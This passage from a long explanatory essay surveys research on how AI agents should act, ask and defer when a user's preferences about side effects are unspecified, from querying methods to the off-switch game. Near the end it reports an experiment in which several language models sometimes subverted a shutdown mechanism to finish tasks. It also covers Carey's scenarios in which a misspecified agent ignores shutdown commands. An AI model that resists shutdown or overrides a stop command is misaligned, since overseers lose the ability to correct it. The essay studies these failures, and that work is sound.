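The possible loss from the papers is also limited. In the worked decision, the worst result is −10, 18 points below going round them. If the stack contained the only signed copy of a will, the loss would be far larger but still finite. The main theorem requires an omitted attribute whose minimum is low enough to reduce the user's utility to the chosen level, and for most levels a stack of papers is not enough.

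The first result, that omitted attributes fall to their minimum, is therefore a fair guide to what happens to papers on a floor the robot has to clean, but the theorem about unlimited loss is not. That theorem comes closer to fitting a robot permanently instructed to run the house as cheaply as possible. Such a robot would never finish its task, and heating, food and repairs would all use money it was trying to save. It could keep cutting back on whatever its reward left out, and neglecting some of those things, such as boiler servicing, can do much more harm than misplacing a stack of papers.

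## How can an agent plan and ask when preferences are left open?

A robot could avoid harming anything its reward leaves out by leaving all of it unchanged, but then it might be unable to do its job. For example, it cannot clean the whole floor without moving the papers lying on it. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) keeps this restriction but lets the robot ask the user for permission to change particular features. The robot has a complete list of the features it could change but doesn't yet know which ones the user would allow it to change.

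### Free, locked and unknown features

The robot sorts the features into three groups. It knows that it may change the free features, such as its own position and the cleanliness of the floor. It knows that it must not change the locked features, such as the position of the vase. The rest, including the position of the papers, are unknown features, which the robot does not know whether it may change.

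The model assumes that the user has a view about every feature, so the user's features fall into only two groups, free and locked. It also assumes that the robot's record never puts a feature in the wrong group, though it may leave some features unclassified.

When the robot acts, it treats unknown features as locked, so it leaves the papers alone, just as it would under a default prohibition. But its record still distinguishes "unknown" from "locked", which lets it ask about the papers. The answer may move them into the free group and make a better plan available.

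### Planning without unapproved changes

A policy is a rule for what to do in each state. Zhang and colleagues call a policy safely optimal if it earns the highest reward among the policies that never change a locked or unknown feature. The robot finds one with a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. The variable x(s, a) is the number of times the robot expects to take action a in state s, with later occasions counting for less. If r(s, a) is the reward for taking that action, the robot maximises

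Σ x(s, a) r(s, a).

The first constraint makes the numbers fit the way the world works. For every state s′,

Σ x(s′, a′) = γ Σ x(s, a) T(s′ | s, a) + δ(s′, s₀).

The left side is how often the robot is in s′, found by adding up all the actions a′ it takes there, and the right side adds up the ways it can get there. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′, γ is the discount on later steps, and δ is 1 if s′ is the starting state s₀ and 0 otherwise.

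The second constraint protects the user:

x(s, a) = 0 for every action a, in every state s where a locked or unknown feature differs from its initial value.

In the kitchen, this rules out every state in which the vase or the papers have moved, so the robot goes around the papers and scores 8. Because this is a constraint and not a penalty, no reward for cleaning under the papers could outweigh it. Like a maximin robot, this robot also ignores how likely the user is to mind. It has to leave even a candy wrapper on the floor until someone tells it that it may pick the wrapper up.

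### A switch behind a carpet, boxes and doors

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the design with a robot that has to turn off a switch as quickly as is safe. Its surroundings contain a carpet, three boxes and three doors. Door 1 is open and the other two are closed. The robot knows that it may change its own position and the switch, but not whether it may dirty the carpet, move a box, or open or close a door. The four routes that matter are, from fastest to slowest:

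1. Cross the carpet, which makes it dirty.
2. Go through door 1, move box 1 out of the way and open door 2.
3. Go through door 1, move box 2 out of the way and open door 2.
4. Go through door 1, walk round all the boxes and open door 2.

Each route changes at least one unknown feature, so the robot can't reach the switch safely until it has asked the user something. The best route never involves box 3 or door 3, whatever the user allows, so the robot doesn't need to ask about them.

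A dominating policy is one that is safely optimal for some combination of answers. The relevant features are the unknown features that dominating policies change. Here the dominating policies are the four routes, and the relevant features are the carpet, boxes 1 and 2, and door 2.

The robot could find them by solving the linear program for every combination of permissions, but seven unknown features have 128 combinations. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm builds up the list gradually. It first assumes that every unknown feature is free and finds the carpet route. It then locks the carpet and finds the route past box 1. With the carpet and box 1 locked, it finds the route past box 2, and with the carpet and both boxes locked, it finds the long way round. If it locks the carpet and door 2, it finds no route. It skips the other combinations because their results follow from these. For instance,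 if only box 1 is locked, the carpet route is still available and still the fastest. The algorithm solves 5 linear programs for the 16 combinations of the four relevant features. In the worst case it must solve one for every combination, so the method becomes slow when many features are relevant.

The papers on the kitchen floor are relevant because the robot would move them if it could, while a stack on a high shelf would be irrelevant. Even if the robot doesn't know the user's wishes about hundreds of objects, it may have only two or three questions worth asking.

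### Choosing what to ask

Suppose the robot asks about the carpet and door 2, and the user allows it to open the door but not to dirty the carpet. The robot can now take the long way round, the slowest of the four routes. It could stop asking and take that route, or ask about the boxes in the hope of finding a faster route.

Zhang and colleagues concentrate on a robot that may interrupt the user once, with a query about at most k features. It chooses the query by minimax regret, which the kitchen robot used earlier to choose an action. Let u(Q, C) be the value of the robot's best safe policy after it has asked about the features in Q, if C is the set of features the user would allow it to change. The maximum regret of Q is

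MR(Q) = max [u(Q′, C) − u(Q, C)],

taken over every other query Q′ of the same size and every possible C. The robot picks the query whose maximum regret is smallest.

Imagine that a stool is also in the way in the kitchen. Again using invented numbers, going round both objects scores 8, moving only the stool scores 8.5, moving only the papers scores 9.5 and moving both scores 10. The robot can ask about only one object. If it asks about the papers, the worst outcome is that the user says no but would have let it move the stool. The robot then scores 8 when it could have scored 8.5, a regret of 0.5. If it asks about the stool, the worst outcome is that the user says no but would have let it move the papers. That regret is 1.5, so the robot asks about the papers.

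The robot would ask about them even if it assigned a very high probability to the user refusing, because minimax regret ignores probabilities. In that case, a question about the stool might be more useful on average. But a badly chosen question can't lead this robot to make an unapproved change, because the linear program still determines its actions. Designers can therefore use rough, fast methods to choose questions without weakening this protection.

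A user can permit a change on the condition that the robot later undoes it. Zhang and colleagues consider doors that the robot may open as long as it closes them before it finishes. A kitchen user might likewise let the robot lift the papers if it puts them back. These conditions give the robot more questions it could ask, some of them hardly worth asking. Closing a door takes the switch robot one extra step, so it gains more by finding out whether it may walk on the carpet than by finding out whether it may leave the door open.

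### Tests on a grid of carpets

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 6-by-6 grid. The robot started in one corner and had to turn off a switch in the opposite corner. Ten clean carpets lay in random positions, and the robot had not been told which ones it was allowed to dirty. Crossing a carpet carried no penalty, while crossing any other square carried a random penalty of up to 1 point, so the robot generally preferred the carpets. The left column and the top row never had carpets, which guaranteed at least one safe route. The robot could ask one query before it moved. They ran 1,500 trials, each with a different arrangement of carpets.

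They compared their algorithm with five alternatives: an exhaustive search of all queries about relevant features, an existing greedy method that adds features to the query step by step, random queries about relevant features, random queries about any unknown features, and no query. They scored each by maximum regret, scaled so that 0 is the best possible query and 1 is a useless one.

The algorithm always found a query as good as the one from the exhaustive search, and needed less computing time as k grew. The greedy method did well when k was small but fell behind at intermediate values. The gap was widest when the robot could ask about 4 of 10 relevant features. When it could ask about nearly all of them, the choice mattered little and every method found good queries.

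The algorithm is built to minimise this score, so its perfect result confirms that it works as designed, not that minimax regret is the right goal. Zhang and colleagues also measured average regret, with a fixed probability that the user would allow each change. Their algorithm still beat the greedy method unless that probability was close to 1 or so low that questions rarely helped. None of these tests involved people, and the simulated user always knew the answer.

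### When there may be no safe plan

The minimax-regret algorithm improves on a safe policy that the robot already has. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, consider a robot that starts without one, like the switch robot before its first question. It asks about one feature at a time until it either finds a safe policy or proves that none exists. They count a policy as safe only if it also achieves the goal, because otherwise the robot could satisfy every constraint by standing still.

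This robot has a prior probability that the user allows each change, and it tries to ask as few questions as possible on average. Suppose it can clean a patch of kitchen floor by moving either the papers and the stool or the papers and the rug. Its prior probability that the user allows the move is 0.5 for the papers, 0.6 for the stool, and 0.6 for the rug.

A natural approach is to pick the plan most likely to be allowed and ask about its most promising part, here the stool or the rug. Zhang and colleagues calculate that this takes 2.24 questions on average in a problem with the same structure. Asking about the papers first takes 1.7, because a refusal rules out both plans at once. The robot stops after one question half the time. Otherwise it asks about the stool, and if the user refuses that, about the rug:

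1 + 0.5 · (1 + 0.4) = 1.7.

To show that a safe plan exists, the robot needs permission for the papers and for one of the other objects. To show that none exists, it needs a refusal about the papers or about both of the others. Zhang and colleagues express each of these tasks as a set-cover problem, in which the goal is to choose as few items as possible so that every set in a collection contains at least one of them. Their simpler method asks about the feature whose answer is expected to make the most progress on the two problems combined.

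The best first question depends on the prior. If the probability that the user allows the robot to move an object is 0.9 for the papers and 0.1 for each of the other objects, the simpler method still starts with the papers and needs 2.71 questions on average. A second method also estimates the probability that a safe plan exists. It starts with the stool or the rug, because the answers will probably show that no safe plan exists, and needs 2.09 questions on average.

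In simulated grids with 10 to 14 carpets, both methods asked nearly as few questions as the best possible strategy. With 14 carpets, computing that strategy took about 41 seconds per question, and the two methods were much faster. They also performed well in a 10 by 10 grid with 40 carpets, although Zhang and colleagues could compare them there only with an imaginary questioner who already knew the answers.

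If no safe plan exists, the robot stops and tells the user. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, consider this unsuitable when a robot should finish its task while doing as little harm as it can. They suggest that if avoiding a rug made a job take ten times as long, the user might prefer a little dirt on the rug. They also object that Zhang and colleagues' robots must be told in advance which side effects are possible. A designer who never thought about what pushing a box does to a rug will not have included a feature for it.

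In one of their own methods, the robot uses feedback it receives after starting work to learn a penalty for side effects. The task takes priority, and the designer limits how much performance the robot may give up to reduce the harm. In another method, a person rearranges the surroundings. In the kitchen, the user could look at the robot's planned route and pick up the papers.

The robot may have to cause some side effects to learn from feedback which ones matter. Saisubramanian and colleagues limit their work to side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic, which probably includes dirtying a rug but not losing the only signed copy of a will.

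### Whitelists and changes the robot did not cause

In *Worrying about the Vase*, Alexander Turner (writing as TurnTrout) proposed a different kind of permission list. The designer writes a whitelist of acceptable changes, such as a dirty floor becoming clean, and the agent loses points for any change not on it. This is an impact measure, which assesses changes to the world and subtracts a penalty for them from the agent's ordinary reward.

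The whitelist covers changes rather than objects, so it can allow a broken vase to become whole without allowing the reverse. A penalty is also more flexible than Zhang and colleagues' constraint. But whitelisting alone gives the robot no reason to ask anything, because it penalises a change nobody has considered in the same way as one the user has refused.

Another objection is that a robot with a whitelist may try to prevent changes it did not cause. Suppose the user starts reordering the papers, and the whitelist does not include that change. If the robot loses points for any unlisted change, it can protect its score by taking the papers away from the user. Alignment researchers call such an agent "clingy". The simulated robot that broke a toy train to stop it moving had a similar problem.

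One remedy is to penalise only changes that would not have happened if the robot had done nothing. The user would have sorted the papers anyway, so the robot would no longer have a reason to interfere. This does not fully solve the problem, because people react to robots. A user who steps aside to let the robot pass might knock over a glass that would otherwise have been safe. The robot would lose points for the broken glass, so it would still have some reason to control where the user walks.

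Zhang and colleagues' linear program has the same weakness in principle, because it rules out states in which the papers have moved, no matter who moved them. A robot that expected the user to pick up the papers would have to stop the user or conclude that it had no safe policy. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that only the robot changes features. That assumption works for a carpet in an empty building, but less well for a kitchen that people are using.

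### From one fixed preference to a changing set

So far the robot has known which questions it could ask. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) also leaves the list of possible preferences open. It starts from assistance games, models in which a person and a robot share a reward that only the person knows. The robot has to infer the reward from what the person does and says.

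In the standard version, the person has a single preference type, θ, which describes everything they want. The designer fixes the set of possible types in advance, and the person's type stays the same throughout the interaction. If the set for the papers contains "leave them", "file them" and "bin them", the robot can be unsure which one the user wants, but it can never conclude that the user wants them scanned. A possibility missing from the set has zero probability, and no evidence can raise it.

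Ma and colleagues replace θ with a set of preferences that can change in size and content, written {θₜⁱ}, where t is the time and i numbers the preferences held at that time. They call the result an Open-Universe Assistance Game. In their example, a user first asks a shopping agent for cake ingredients. The user then decides on a vanilla cake for 12 people, adds that it should contain no dairy, and may later ask for particular brands. Each preference is a goal in ordinary language, and the agent removes a goal after satisfying it.

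The user's preferences can therefore develop during the conversation, whereas Zhang and colleagues assume that the user has a view about everything from the start. Ma and colleagues cite psychology research suggesting that people often construct preferences when asked about them, which fits a user who has never thought about the papers.

The reward is the number of current goals that the agent has satisfied. This makes every goal equally important, so keeping the papers dry would count for no more than putting them in a neat pile. If what the agent says affects which goals the user adopts, this reward could also give it a reason to talk the user into goals that are easy to satisfy.

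### Proposing, removing and ranking goals

No agent can calculate exact probabilities for every goal a person might put into words. Ma and colleagues therefore use language models to approximate this calculation, in a method called GOOD (Goals from Open-ended Dialogue). They do not claim that the method is optimal or that its estimates converge on the right answer.

After each exchange, GOOD works through three steps before it chooses an action:

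1. A language model proposes new sets of goals that fit the conversation, including goals the user has not mentioned. For the kitchen, it might propose "clean the floor, leave the vase, put the papers on the table" and "clean the floor, leave the vase, don't touch the papers".
2. It removes sets that have become irrelevant, unlikely or unsafe, or that largely repeat others.
3. It ranks the remaining sets and passes the likely ones to a planner, which can act on them or continue the conversation.

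The list always includes a placeholder called "Baseline", which stands for some other set of goals that the model has not described. The agent falls back on it when none of the described sets seems likely. Baseline lets the agent represent that the user may want something else, but it gives the planner no information about what that might be.

Ma and colleagues tried two ways of ranking. In the simpler one, a language model picks the likeliest set. In the other, it compares sets in pairs, and the winner gets two winning points while the loser gets two losing points. If both seem equally likely, each gets one winning point, and if both seem equally unlikely, each gets one losing point. With α winning points and β losing points, counting an extra point of each kind that every set starts with, the set's estimated chance of winning is

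α / (α + β).

The agent acts on a set if this estimate is at least 0.85 and its variance, which measures its uncertainty, is at most 0.02. Three clear wins and no losses are enough, since they give an estimate of 7/8, or 0.875. The estimate describes how a set compares with others on the list, not the probability that the user has those goals.

In a small test by Ma and colleagues, ranking candidate answers in pairs helped only when the candidates were supplied. The test used 30 multiple-choice questions with five possible answers each, and four versions of each answer, so the correct answer was always among the 20 candidates. Ranking in pairs chose it every time, while asking a model directly for the likeliest candidate succeeded about 60 percent of the time. When a model had to generate the candidates itself, ranking in pairs was right only 33 percent of the time, about the same as the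 37 percent it got by simply answering the question.

If nobody has mentioned the papers, they don't affect the ranking until the model proposes a goal about them or the user brings them up. The list is open because the agent can extend it, but when the agent plans from the current list, a preference missing from it doesn't affect the plan. The planner also sees the conversation, but that doesn't help if the papers haven't come up there.

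### Shopping, household tasks and code

Ma and colleagues tested GOOD on grocery shopping, household tasks in the AI2-THOR simulator, and programming. Another language model played the user, following a written profile, and was instructed not to reveal the user's preferences too quickly. They used 10 profiles each for shopping, household tasks and writing new code, and 5 for fixing problems in existing code. Conversations could last up to 30 rounds.

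Two of the household users wanted the objects in their room and on their desk arranged. According to their profiles, one finds clutter distracting and wants laptop, pens and books in neat places, while the other likes their things spread out and finds a bit of mess inspiring. An agent that assumed everyone prefers a tidy desk would have satisfied the first user and annoyed the second.

Ma and colleagues compared GOOD with agents that kept no list of goals and worked from either the full conversation or a summary. Language models also judged the results. In each kind of task, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat these agents on task performance, at a somewhat higher cost per round. But the comparison included seven versions of GOOD, each with a different combination of models and ranking methods, and only one model setting for the other agents, so GOOD had more chances to come out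 ahead.

GOOD also scored much higher for interpretability, meaning how easily a judge can trace an action to the agent's reasoning about goals. This result follows from the test's design, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge, because the judges were told to mark down agents that showed no such reasoning.

In a smaller study, people scored some of the results using the same instructions as the model judge. The scores below are percentages. The shopping scores are for the contents of the final basket, and the household task scores are for the agent's actions with four of the profiles.

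| Method | Shopping, people | Shopping, model judge | Household, people | Household, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation, no goal list | 65.1 | 76.2 | 43.8 | 29.1 |
| GOOD, ranking in pairs | 74.8 | 81.6 | 63.5 | 75.9 |
| GOOD, picking the likeliest | 76.8 | 83.8 | 61.9 | 48.1 |

The human scores are the better evidence that tracking goals helps, since GOOD came out ahead in both columns. They give less support to the model judge. Ma and colleagues report correlations between human and model scores of 0.99 for shopping and 0.85 for household tasks, but calculating them from just the three methods' averages gives the same figures, so each correlation seems to rest on only three data points. In the household tasks, people rated the two versions of GOOD about equally, while the model judge scored them 28 points apart.

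The people in this study judged the agent against a written profile rather than their own preferences. A simulated user always has a profile to consult, so these tests can't show how well the method works for someone who hasn't made up their mind.

### A vast list that is still fixed

An assistance game can have an enormous number of possible goals even when the list of goals is fixed. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in a version of Minecraft. Only the person can see the blueprint, so the assistant has to work out the design from what the person builds. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier work.

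The assistant uses a neural network to predict which of ten types of block, including air, belongs at each position in an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, rather than considering the designs one by one. The network also predicts what the person will do next. The assistant uses both predictions to simulate the results of different actions and choose among them. Each correct change to a block earns a point, and each incorrect one loses a point.

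A standard training method, which had to learn to predict the goal and act on it at the same time, failed on this task. The assistant it produced built almost nothing, so it made few mistakes but didn't help. Early in training, most of the assistant's changes were wrong and lost points, and Laidlaw and colleagues think this is why it learned to build so little.

AssistanceZero did much better. In tests with a simulated person, it built about 26 percent of the house and reduced the number of blocks the person had to place or break from 245 to 179. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate human helpers and 4.0 for an expert human. It could also learn from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed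 the rest.

This is stronger evidence of usefulness than Ma and colleagues have for GOOD, because the assistant worked with real people who were trying to finish something. But it learned so effectively partly because the designers had fixed what a goal could be. Every goal specifies a block or air for each position in the grid, and the assistant learns from the training houses which designs are likely. If a player would rather build the roof themselves, no arrangement of blocks can represent that preference, so the assistant still earns full marks for finishing the roof correctly.

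## Do open-world defaults make agents more cautious in novel situations?

A robot may be unsure whether the user cares about the papers and still throw them out, so caution here means observable behaviour: avoiding the papers, asking about them, or deferring (leaving the decision to a person). An open-world default makes a robot more cautious if the robot does these things more often than a closed-world robot would in the same unfamiliar kitchen.

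A novel situation is one with features, or combinations of features, on which the agent has no evidence of the person's preferences. A kitchen can be novel in several ways:

- **A known feature varies for the first time.** The robot has a feature for whether it has moved any papers, but the kitchens in which its designer tested it contained none.
- **Known features occur in a new combination.** All the paper on the floors of the test kitchens was crumpled and lay near the bin. This paper lies near the bin too, but in a neat stack.
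- **The robot has no feature for what matters.** The user cares about the order of the papers, and the robot cannot represent it.

### Why an absent feature keeps its prior

In inverse reward design, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the reward a designer writes as evidence of what the designer wants, and not as a definition of it. They assume that a designer is likely to write a reward that leads to good behaviour in the training environment, the one the designer has in mind. If the designer writes weights v, the probability that the true weights are w is

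P(w | v) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w · φ(v)) / Z(w).

P(w) is the prior. The vector φ(v) contains the expected amount of each feature the robot would encounter in the training environment if it followed v, so w · φ(v) is the value of that behaviour if w is what the designer really wants. β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written.

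If the training kitchen contains no papers, the entry for papers in φ is zero whatever reward the designer writes. The weight on papers is multiplied by zero both in the exponential and in Z(w), so the designer's reward provides no evidence about that weight. If the weights are independent under the prior, the robot's beliefs about the weight on papers do not change.

A small example shows the difference that the training kitchen makes. Suppose the designer can either leave the papers out of the reward or include a penalty of 20 for moving them. The robot's prior that the designer minds is 0.3, and β is 0.1. If a stack lies in the way in the training kitchen, a reward without the penalty makes the robot move it, which is worth −10 to a designer who minds and 10 to one who doesn't. A reward with the penalty makes the robot go round, which is worth 8 to either. The probability of leaving out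 the penalty is then

e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁰·⁸) ≈ 0.14

for a designer who minds and about 0.55 for one who doesn't. If the robot finds no penalty, its probability that the designer minds falls from 0.3 to about 0.10.

If the training kitchen has no papers, both rewards lead to the same behaviour, so either designer is equally likely to write either one and the probability stays at 0.3. An omission from a reward is therefore evidence only if the designer had a chance to notice its effects, just as silence is evidence only if the user had a chance to see the papers.

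The same reasoning covers new combinations of known features. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' tests, the robot has two sensors that always give the same terrain readings during training, so a reward based on either sensor fits the training environment equally well. In the test environment, one sensor reads some cells as grass while the other reads them as the target. A robot that takes the written reward literally may head for these cells, while the inverse reward design robot goes to a target that both sensors recognise. The kitchen robot could similarly notice that "clear away crumpled paper" and "clear away paper near the bin" fit its training equally well but imply different actions for the neat stack.

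### The lava experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a simulated grid called Lavaland. A designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training map is 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. The test map is 66.5 percent dirt, 28.5 percent grass and 5 percent lava. The designer forgot that lava might exist. The researchers measured caution by how often the robot's route crossed a lava cell.

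In the simplest version, the robot has a separate feature for each type of terrain, including lava. A robot that literally follows the written reward has no reason to avoid lava and may go through it. The inverse reward design robot, which also plans for the worst case, reliably avoided it.

The harder versions remove the lava feature. The robot instead receives 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depends on the terrain. The designer wants rewards of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and fits a linear formula to 1,000 examples of these three terrains. This formula gives lava an arbitrary reward. But the numbers for lava differ from those for familiar terrain, and other formulas that penalise lava fit the training map equally well. The robot therefore still avoided lava.

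Every method did much worse when the designer first trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target. The classifier had no label for anything else, so it had a fair chance of labeling at least one lava cell as a target. In effect, the robot makes a closed-world assumption about what kinds of terrain exist before it considers anyone's preferences. A kitchen robot whose camera software labels every object as furniture or litter could lose the papers in the same way.

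An agent can therefore be cautious about something it has no name for if it can observe a difference. The order of the papers is a harder case, because a sorted stack and a shuffled one may look identical from above.

### Uncertainty or the planner?

The experiment does not show how much of the avoidance came from the robot's uncertainty and how much from its worst-case planning, because no robot in it had only one of them. In theory, though, the avoidance needs both. Without worst-case planning, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, only the average weight on lava would count, and if that were zero, the robot would drive straight through. Worst-case planning alone would not help a closed-world robot, because that robot considers only one possible reward.

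It also needs a reference point. Suppose again that the user will either lose 20 points or gain 20 if the robot moves the papers, and that the robot cannot ask. A designer can code the papers feature as 1 if the robot has moved them and 0 if not, or as 0 if it has moved them and −1 if not. For each possible user, the difference between moving the papers and going round them is the same under both codings, but the worst case for each action changes with the coding.

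| Coding | Option | User would lose 20 | User would gain 20 | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if moved, 0 if not | Move the papers | −10 | 30 | −10 |
| | Go round them | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 0 if moved, −1 if not | Move the papers | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| | Go round them | 28 | −12 | −12 |

The worst-case planner goes round the papers under the first coding and moves them under the second. Minimax regret doesn't depend on the coding, because it uses only the differences. But in this example it selects moving the papers, because the largest regret is 18 for moving them and 22 for going round.

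Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several reference points for zero reward. If the robot's starting state always scores zero, the robot tends to stay where it is when it is very unsure. If the average behaviour in training scores zero, the robot tries to do what it would have done in training. The second option worked best in a preliminary test, possibly because the test maps resembled the training maps, but they expect the right choice to depend on the situation. They also found that taking the worst case separately at each step was more robust than taking it over a whole route. They suspect this is because the robot works from a limited sample of possible rewards. The stepwise method needs only one sampled reward that penalises lava, whereas the whole-route method needs a single sampled reward that captures the worst case for every terrain.

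A robot that plans this way also avoids unfamiliar things that the user would like, such as a giant pot of gold, an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. They expect that robots will need to use their uncertainty to ask the designer further questions.

### Pessimism with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent for environments in which nobody can list everything that might go wrong. The agent considers a large set of world-models, each of which predicts the observations and rewards that would follow any sequence of actions. Starting with the most probable, it selects models until their combined probability exceeds a fraction β. It then finds each policy's lowest expected reward under any of the selected models and chooses the policy for which this value is highest.

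This agent has little reason to try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, which may be a person or a policy known to be safe. At each step, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs. It lets the mentor choose the action if the mentor's policy seems better under these models than the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

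Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Let the event be the papers getting wet. Alongside the true world-model, the agent considers a second model that makes the same predictions as long as the papers stay dry, but predicts zero reward for ever once they get wet. While the papers are dry, no observation can count against the second model without counting equally against the true one. If β is high enough, the second model therefore stays among those the agent plans for. Under that model, wetting the papers is worth nothing, so the agent either does something else or defers. The probability that it ever wets the papers for the first time without the mentor choosing the action is at most

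(1 − β) / (c · w),

where w is the prior probability of the true model and c is the prior of the second model divided by w. If c · w is 0.01, for example, β must be at least 0.9999 to guarantee a probability of no more than 1 percent.

Nobody has to tell the agent about wet papers, or even know in advance that they matter. The theorem also applies to events the user would welcome, such as the first time anyone files the papers. The mentor can set a precedent by filing them, and the theorem then no longer applies to filing.

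The agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers approaches zero. Cohen and Hutter give no limit on how long this takes. They assume that the agent's sets of models include the true world and the mentor's true policy, and that its world-models are complex enough to detect the event in question. The main drawback is that calculating the agent's beliefs is intractable unless the set of models is very simple. The agent's caution again comes from planning for the worst case. If it averaged over the same models, it would weight the one that predicts disaster from wet papers only by that model's probability.

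### Asking when a situation looks unfamiliar

An agent can also judge novelty by distance instead of calculating probabilities for models of the world. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent whose goal is to avoid catastrophe, defined as any irreparable harm. At each step the agent has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and its overall chance is the product of the chances at each step. It never observes these chances and learns only by asking a mentor what they would do.

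The agent relies on an assumption called local generalisation. If x is the present situation, x′ an earlier one, π(x) the mentor's action in x, and μ(x, a) the chance of avoiding catastrophe by taking action a in x, then

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

The right side is a constant L times the distance between the situations, so copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do now.

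This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks a mentor for help on a shrinking share of its steps is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the long run, even if the mentor would always avoid one. They get a positive result by also assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless.

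Their agent predicts what the mentor would do, then looks for the most similar earlier situation in which it asked the mentor and the mentor chose that action. If even that situation is too different, it asks the mentor. A kitchen robot about to move the papers would look for the most similar thing the user had let it move. A stack of newspapers might be close enough, but a sock would not. As the number of steps grows, the agent's extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor approaches zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks.

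*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends this to agents that must also earn reward where some actions have permanent effects. Without help, such an agent may have no way to tell which of two untried actions leads to permanently high reward and which to permanently low reward. With a mentor, its average shortfall in reward per step approaches zero, and it asks for help less and less often.

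The price is a large number of questions. If situations vary along n dimensions, the bound on the number of questions in T steps grows roughly as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

Ignoring constants, that is 1,000 questions in 10,000 steps if n is 1, and about 6,600 if n is 10. A kitchen varies in far more than ten ways. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that giving the agent some data at the start could reduce the number of questions considerably. The agent also has to measure distances between situations perfectly, which is like having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody has built one. If the robot's measure gives a sorted stack and a shuffled one the same description, the distance between them is zero, and permission to move one will count as permission to move the other.

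### Why the incentive to defer fades

In the off-switch game, an agent has a reason to defer even in familiar situations, because waiting for a person's decision is valuable whenever an action might either help or do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive this by assuming that the agent is uncertain about what the person wants and that the person is at least somewhat rational.

The first assumption weakens as the robot learns. Suppose the user minds some fraction of the time, and the robot initially considers every fraction equally likely. After n permissions in a row, the probability that the user minds next time is 1/(n + 2). With the earlier stakes, asking is worthwhile only if this probability is above 1/36, so the robot stops asking after 34 permissions. That seems reasonable if the next stack is more old newspapers. But if the next stack is tax documents and the robot classes them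 with the newspapers, it will move them without asking. The argument for deference therefore holds in a novel situation only if the robot becomes uncertain again.

The robot's uncertainty about a person's preferences matters more when the person is less rational. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, a robot that is very sure what an irrational person wants has less incentive to let them switch it off, while a robot that is too unsure defers so often that it is of little use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) considers a robot that estimates a person's utilities from their reported preferences. If the person is fully rational, the robot never disables its off switch. If the person's rationality is limited, the robot must be uncertain about their utilities to leave the switch alone, but the result does not show that uncertainty is enough.

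People with incomplete preferences can look less rational than they are. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers someone who has to choose between options they find incomparable. Such a user might choose filing on Monday and scanning on Thursday. A robot that assumes the user has a complete ranking would treat one of these choices as an error, and so have less reason to defer to the user. A robot that allows for incomparable options can avoid this mistake.

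Language models sometimes fail to defer even when a person's wish is explicit. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which a model had three tasks to complete and received a warning that starting the next one would lead to its shutdown. Several models available in 2025, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted the shutdown mechanism to finish the tasks. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which normally takes priority, than when it was in the user's message. The experiment tested obedience to a stated instruction, so it is not evidence about how these models treat unstated preferences.

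### When the true preference is missing

Uncertainty also fails to protect the user if every answer the agent considers possible is wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) presents scenarios in which an error in the reward functions an agent considers possible removes the agent's incentive to follow shutdown commands. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original form of the assistance game.) The agent has a reason to obey a command to stop only if the command carries information about which actions are valuable.

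Suppose a programmer has classed all paper on the floor as litter, so every reward the robot considers possible gives moving the papers a weight of zero or more. The robot may be very unsure whether the weight is 0 or 20, but it is certain that moving the papers does no harm, so waiting has a value of zero in the off-switch formula. If the user shouts "Stop!", none of the robot's candidate rewards makes stopping the right choice, so the robot can only interpret the shout as a mistake.

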